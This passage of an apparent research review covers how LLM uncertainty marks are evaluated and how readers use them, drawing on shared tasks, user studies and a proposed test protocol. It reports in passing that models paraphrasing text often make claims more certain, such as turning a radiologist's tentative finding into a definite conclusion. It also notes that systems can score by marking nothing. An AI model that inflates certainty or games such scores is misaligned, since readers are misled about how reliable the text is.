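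The calibration error for average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end. Mistakes also came in clusters. When 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. In the DNA task, the researchers altered earlier letters and had the model continue, which confirmed that mistakes cause more mistakes. A test on a thousand claims from 50 answers therefore gives weaker evidence than a test on a thousand claims from separate answers.

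Even exact answers need a scoring convention. SALT compares units by position, so if a model skips one letter of DNA, most of the later letters count as wrong. Amit and colleagues found that aligning the answers first raised accuracy, especially on the logic task. They still prefer comparing by position because a number in the wrong cell of a matrix is a real mistake. Alignment would be fairer for a biography, where leaving out the birthplace doesn't make the next fact wrong.

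### Where an error begins and ends

When an answer is in ordinary prose, people have to decide which words are wrong. Teams in Mu-SHROOM, a SemEval-2025 competition, had to find the errors in models' answers in 14 languages. For each character, the organisers compared a team's probability that it was part of an error with the share of annotators who had marked it. They reported high disagreement among the annotators.

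*HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry for English. Its confidence scores correlated moderately with the annotators' marks, but its spans overlapped relatively little with theirs. The team found span boundaries very hard to pinpoint, because errors are often subtle and depend on context.

Suppose three annotators mark the mistake in "She died in 1931". One marks "1931", another marks "in 1931" and the third marks "died in 1931". All three object to the year, but a system that marks only "1931" gets very different scores depending on how the organisers combine the annotations:

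| Characters that count as wrong | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Any that at least one annotator marked (12) | 4/12, or 0.33 |
| Any that at least two marked (7) | 4/7, or 0.57 |
| Only those that all three marked (4) | 4/4, or 1 |

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to Mu-SHROOM that uses the first rule. In this competition, teams looked for errors in answers to questions about images. Each character's label is a third, two thirds or 1, depending on how many of three annotators marked it (*SKstars at SHROOM*, 2026). The organisers also calculate a rank correlation between these labels and the system's probabilities. This is more forgiving than overlap, because a system gets credit if its confidence broadly rises and falls with the annotators' agreement.

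Annotators of the sample answer agreed that one sentence was wrong, but not on where the problem started or what type of error it was. In that sentence, a model describing a protest banner says that the writing "includes mathematical symbols such as a fraction", along with an equation. Two annotators marked a long stretch, one starting at "includes" and the other at "mathematical". Parts of the same stretch also have shorter marks, under a different type of error. Youtie complained of similar disagreement among editors in their use of dots.

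The best average scores across four languages were 0.51 for overlap and 0.58 for correlation. TÜRKSAT led in English with 0.48 and 0.55. The team vroom-vroom, which led in French, Italian and Chinese, trained models to write tags around the errors in an answer and give a confidence for each. These scores aren't comparable with those from Mu-SHROOM because the answers are about images. Both competitions test systems that check finished answers, so they measure how well a system places marks but not whether a model leaves out difficult claims to avoid marking them.

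A system can also score points by marking nothing. If an answer has no errors and the system marks none, it counts as a perfect match. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers had no errors, depending on the language. If a fifth of answers need no marks, a system that never marks anything gets an average overlap of 0.2. The competing systems marked nothing in 31% to 46% of answers, so they missed every error in many faulty ones. Vázquez and colleagues suggest a separate score for answers with nothing to mark.

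The rankings were unstable too, even with about 1,200 test answers per language. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the English answers, TÜRKSAT's rank had a 95% interval from 1st to 10th, so small differences on such a leaderboard mean very little.

### When the labels are wrong

When annotators disagree about where a span starts or ends, the disagreement is visible in their annotations. An automatic fact-checker's mistakes are harder to notice, because it gives every claim a definite label, including the claims it gets wrong.

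Amit and colleagues calculated how random labelling errors affect measured discrimination when half of the units are right and half wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the true discrimination is A, the measured value falls by about e × (2A − 1). With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect score of 1 becomes 0.90, and 0.80 becomes 0.74. Scores fall more for methods with higher true discrimination, so the measured differences between methods shrink.

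The damage is greater when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a model marks exactly those 100. The fact-checker mislabels a random 10% of the claims:

| | Labelled false | Labelled true |
|---|---|---|
| False, and marked | 90 | 10 |
| True, and plain | 90 | 810 |

Measured against these labels, perfect marks have a precision of 90% but a recall of only 50%, because 90 of the 180 claims labelled false are actually true. Their discrimination falls from 1 to 0.74. The 10% labelling error rate assumed here is lower than that of the labeller Obeso and colleagues used.

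Labelling errors can also favour one method over another. Amit and colleagues warn that this can happen when labels and confidence scores share a bias. For example, a fact-checker and the model it is checking might have learned the chemist Wendling's birth year from the same faulty obituary. The fact-checker would then accept the wrong year, 1874, as correct and penalise any model that marked it as uncertain.

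People should therefore recheck the labels on a random sample of all claims. Rechecking only the cases where the marks and labels disagree would reveal the 90 true claims in this example, but it would miss any false claim that both the model and the fact-checker had accepted.

### Faithful marks and true ones

Evaluators, like developers labeling training data, must choose whether to compare the marks with the truth or with the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked whether language models can "faithfully express their intrinsic uncertainty in words". A model is faithful in this sense if its wording matches its own uncertainty, whether or not its answers are correct. A simple score for faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the confidence the model's wording conveys and the agreement among its repeated answers.

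Faithfulness and truth differ when a model is consistently wrong or is right by luck. Suppose that, as before, nine of ten samples say Wendling was born in 1874 and four of ten name Leipzig, but he was actually born in 1875 and did study at Leipzig.

| Claim | Share of samples | Stated confidence | Gap from the samples | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1874 (false) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
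| Born in 1874 (false) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Studied at Leipzig (true) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Studied at Leipzig (true) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A high confidence in 1874 is perfectly faithful but misleads the reader. Lowering it would prevent the reader's mistake but make the mark unfaithful. For Leipzig, a confidence of 0.4 is the better policy despite its higher penalty here, because the model would be wrong more often than right over many such guesses.

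Later work shows the same split between faithfulness and accuracy. Liu and Cohan's test of hedging phrases measured only faithfulness, and metacognitive training gave Llama more faithful but less accurate confidence scores than ordinary reinforcement learning did. UNCLE falls between the two standards. It classes a fact as unknown if all five of the model's answers are wrong, even if they all give the same wrong date. It therefore requires a mark on a consistent false belief, which a faithfulness test would leave unmarked.

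Readers need marks that match the truth, but faithfulness is more useful to developers for finding out what to fix. If a model's repeated answers disagree but its wording is confident, the developer should train it to express uncertainty. If the answers agree on something false, the model needs better information, such as a search result or a second model's opinion.

### A proposed test

The following protocol is a proposal that combines the more reliable parts of these tests.

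1. The evaluator writes questions with a fixed list of required facts, as in UNCLE. They should range from famous subjects to obscure ones, and some should be so easy that a good answer needs no marks.
2. A separate set of questions asks the model to restore hidden parts of known texts and mark the restorations it doubts.
3. Three people independently label a random sample of the claims and underline the words that someone would have to change. An automatic fact-checker labels the rest, and the evaluator estimates its error rates from the human sample.
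4. The evaluator fixes the threshold for marking on one set of questions and tests it on another, including subjects that were not in the first set.
5. The model answers each question ten more times, which gives a faithfulness score alongside the scores for truth.
6. The evaluator compares the marks with marking nothing, marking everything, deleting the marked claims, and placing the same number of marks at random.

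The second step borrows from the tests of Ithaca and Aeneas, whose developers hid letters in published inscriptions. It needs texts that the model can't have memorised, such as an archive's unpublished transcriptions. Suppose a page of parish minutes reads:

> The vestry met on [8 letters], 4 March 1841, and paid Mr [5 letters] £[2 digits] for the roof.

| Hidden text | What the model can work out | A good restoration |
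|---|---|---|
| Thursday | The day, from the date | Thursday |
| Baker | A likely name, if a Mr Baker repairs the church elsewhere on the page | Baker (?) |
| 14 | Nothing beyond the number of digits | A gap |

The evaluator knows the exact wording, so nobody has to judge whether a restoration is right or where an error begins. Names, dates and amounts work best, because a synonym for an ordinary word could also be a reasonable restoration. The amounts also help detect memorisation, since a model that confidently restores £14 has probably seen the text before.

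Masked passages would show whether a model can distinguish a restoration that the context requires from one that the context only allows, a difference that mattered a great deal to Dow. They don't test recall of facts about the world, so they can't replace the factual questions.

Planted errors would also be useful. SHROOM-Visions includes 1,600 answers in which people deliberately wrote mistakes, and annotators agreed more about these than about models' own errors. Planted errors also don't go out of date when a new model appears. But they test only whether a system can find errors in someone else's text. Rankings based on them agreed less well with rankings based on randomly chosen model answers, so an evaluator should use both planted errors and randomly chosen answers.

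About 340 marked claims would be enough to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points, if the claims were independent. A model that marks 30% of its claims, as in the 20-claim example, would have to make more than 1,100 claims to reach that number, or about 57 answers of that length. Since errors cluster within answers, 100 answers or more would be safer, and the evaluator should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole answers. Comparing two good models would take many more answers.

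The evaluator should publish the results for the four questions separately, because in an average, high coverage could offset misplaced marks.

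## What readers do with marked text

Accurate marks don't help readers who ignore or misunderstand them. Most experiments on how readers use marks involved models from 2022 to 2024, so they are better evidence about how people react to marks than about how well current models place them.

### Marks on the right words

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a technology company three short coding tasks, each with a flawed solution from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens Codex had found least probable, and one with highlights on the tokens most likely to need editing. To find those, the researchers had watched six other people fix each solution and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. Each method highlighted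 about 200 characters in total.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed by the finished code | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

The highlights based on editing clearly directed people to the right places. People also worked faster with them than with the probability highlights, though the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The probability highlights had almost no effect. They often fell on correct code that Codex could have written in several ways, and one programmer called them "noise". However, the highlights based on editing required other people to have already fixed the same code, so the experiment shows that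 good placement helps but not how to achieve it in a new answer.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, found a larger benefit. They paid 120 people to compare pairs of cars by cargo space and length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement that the model had given a low probability. One group saw no colours, another saw low-probability numbers in red, and a third saw those in red and more probable numbers in green. Without colours, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% with both.

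The colours worked by prompting people to ask again, mostly when the answers were wrong. Among those in the two colour groups who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 asked a useful follow-up question in the last task, compared with 5 of 24 in the task before, where the answers were mostly right. Without colours, only 2 of 19 followed up in either task, although all 19 got a right answer in the earlier task and a wrong one in the last.

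Checking was unusually easy in this experiment because the researchers supplied the tool with correct measurements for every query after the first in that task, whereas a real model might repeat its mistake.

Good placement of marks may also matter less to people who already check everything. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional editors correct machine translations with possible errors highlighted. The effects of human-made and automatic highlights differed only modestly. How much the highlights helped depended heavily on the language, the subject and the editor's speed.

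### Distrust of sound text

A mark can make readers wary of the whole answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. One group saw advice with improbable tokens highlighted in red or pink, and another saw advice that ended with a fixed reminder to verify it. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

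| | Plain advice | Highlights | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| Average of the two | 55% | 57% | 64% |

The highlights helped people reject bad advice. People also seem to have rejected more good advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. If good and bad advice were equally common, people would have made the right choice only slightly more often with highlights than without. The highlights also made people worse at judging their own answers, since their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

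The reminder did best on the logic questions, which suggests that blanket disclaimers can help. But it had no clear advantage on the jar task, and two logic questions are a narrow test. Bo and colleagues told people not to consult outside sources, so anyone who noticed a highlight could think harder about the marked text but couldn't look it up.

Highlights can even reduce checking. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. People who saw confidence highlights trusted the answers less and were less willing to share them. They also clicked less and spent less time on the answers, the opposite of what happened with the cars.

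Li and Aral conclude that highlights lower trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their experiment can't quite show this, because no answer had only high-confidence highlights, which were green. The same people saw some answers with only low-confidence highlights, in orange, and others with both colors. Trust fell less with both colors than with orange alone, so green may have partly offset the effect of orange.

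In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), Do and colleagues found the opposite. They compared six ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was. People preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its score, and they trusted the model more with it than with plain text. Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement, since colouring every phrase also shows readers which phrases scored well.

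Neither experiment shows whether people caught more errors. More trust is good only if the text is reliable, and Li and Aral deliberately made their highlights independent of answer quality.

### Trust in unmarked text

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight hard medical questions. Each person saw answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no marks and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument. The fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shades for less probable words.

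Shading the words raised people's agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the model was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%), so accuracy didn't improve. People may have taken the pale words as a sign of high confidence, but models can give high probabilities to false statements.

People who saw the diagram were less sure of their own answers, but they also followed fewer links and did fewer searches. They were no more accurate than the others, so the diagram seems to have replaced outside checking without being as useful.

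Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers who see SpanUQ's highlights on part of an answer may assume that somebody has checked the rest. The risk is greatest for errors that a model repeats consistently, because SpanUQ tends to leave those unmarked.

In one coding task in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the only highlighted character was a surplus zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw the highlight left this bug in, compared with two of the eleven who saw no highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlight made people more likely to miss the bug. Across all three tasks, judging by the study's figures, people changed the tokens outside these highlights about equally often, roughly 13% of the time, whether or not they saw the highlights.

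Highlights can also look like an endorsement. *HoT* (2025), which describes a system that highlights the facts supporting an answer, warns that this may lead people to accept wrong answers. Another model rated each highlight so that doubtful ones could be made fainter. It gave low confidence to 14% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6% of those in right answers. But 73% of the highlights in wrong answers still got high confidence, so most would have stayed bright.

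Together, the experiments suggest that marks help people catch errors when the marks fall on actual mistakes and the answer is easy to check. Both conditions held in the car experiment. In the logic and medical experiments, the marks came from token probabilities, and the questions were hard even for people who tried to check. No experiment varied the placement of marks and the ease of checking separately, so this explanation is untested.

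### What readers think confidence means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had verified the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

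After conducting interviews, one study tested labels, percentages and source indicators on 5,151 people. These slightly changed what people thought of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. They all applied to whole answers, so the experiment shows little about marking spans. However, one interviewee suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold with a request to check them.

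Hedging phrases can have a much stronger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer introduced in different ways:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports figures in multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" may be due to chance. The 4% figure matters more than that gap, because if readers treat "maybe 1931" as worthless, they lose a useful lead.

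The grammar of a hedge also affects how much readers rely on an answer. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has extensive experience marking individual statements for a wide audience. Its authors rate their confidence in a statement as very low, low, medium, high or very high, based on the evidence and how far experts agree. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that IPCC authors broadly adopted this scale after the panel issued guidelines in 2010. They leave out most statements with very low confidence, so readers rarely see that rating.

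The panel also has a separate scale for likelihood. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), which describes an experiment comparing the panel's phrases with percentages, lists some of the scale's definitions: "unlikely" means 0–33%, "likely" means 66–100% and "virtually certain" means 99–100%. In the older studies that Duan and colleagues combined, people put "likely" at 66% on average, the bottom of the panel's range. Budescu and colleagues found in a 2009 experiment that readers' estimates differed from the official ranges even when they had the definitions in front of them.

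Separate scales for likelihood and confidence can be hard to combine. An expert can say with very high confidence that a fair coin is "about as likely as not" to land heads, but "virtually certain (low confidence)" sounds like a contradiction. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review, cites earlier work warning that such combinations may confuse readers. This is another argument for using a single mark in a chatbot's answers.

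### When the answer leaves the screen

Readers who understand a mark may still lose it when they copy the text. Oehler copied a restored word without its brackets in 1909, and a chatbot's user can lose a highlight by pasting the answer into a plain-text email. A typed "(?)" would remain in the email, but the explanation of what it means might be left out.

When models rewrite text, they tend to make its claims more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models changed the certainty of the original in up to 75% of outputs, and that most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as less certain. In one example, Qwen3 8B paraphrased a radiologist's tentative finding as a definite conclusion. When models paraphrased medical text repeatedly, their tendency to add certainty grew by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth version.

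*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos made conversational hedges less common, but not formal ones. A summariser may drop "I think" as padding but keep "it is possible that" as part of the claim. This is a reason to prefer a formal mark, although the study didn't test symbols such as "(?)".

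Both studies measured hedging words. There seem to be no comparable figures for how often people drop marks when copying, or how often translation removes them. Translation is also likely to cause errors, because "probably" and its nearest equivalent in another language may suggest different probabilities.

Doubt can also disappear when one program passes an answer to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this to interfaces that accept only one answer. A model may assign similar probabilities to 1931 and 1932 as a person's year of death. If the database has a single field for that year, the model has to enter one of them, and the next program treats it as certain.

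Sometimes a program keeps the confidence but doesn't record which claim it applies to. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) calls this structural flattening. If a program stores the botanist's biography with a single confidence of 0.4, nobody can tell that the number applied only to the date.

### Keeping doubt attached to the claim

The database can avoid both problems by storing the doubt with the year:

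```json
"died": {
  "value": 1931,
  "confidence": 0.4,
  "alternative": 1932,
  "basis": "4 of 10 sampled answers"
}
```

A program can display this record as "1931 (?)", with the question mark in the text itself so that it survives copying. If another model summarises the biography, the program can search the summary for "1931" and restore a missing mark. The search would miss a statement that Harcastle, born in about 1868, "lived to about 63", which depends on the same doubtful year without mentioning it. The program could catch such statements only if the summarising model listed the claims it used for each one.

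*From 'May' to 'Is'* found that prompting a model to preserve uncertainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it, and that having the model always choose its most probable next token made the distortion worse. A developer should therefore compare each rewrite with the stored record.

Attaching a reason to each mark would help readers decide what to do. Some of the programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues complained that highlights didn't show whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the line. For the botanist, the mark could read "1931 (? – other answers gave 1932)". The reason is short enough to copy with the date, and it comes from the samples, so it can't simply be made up.

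But reasons can also discourage checking, as the medical diagrams did, and links can create unearned trust. Li and Aral found that broken or invented references raised trust in AI answers about as much as valid ones did. So a program should test any link before attaching it to a mark, and the linked page should give a date of death for Harcastle that the reader can compare with 1931.
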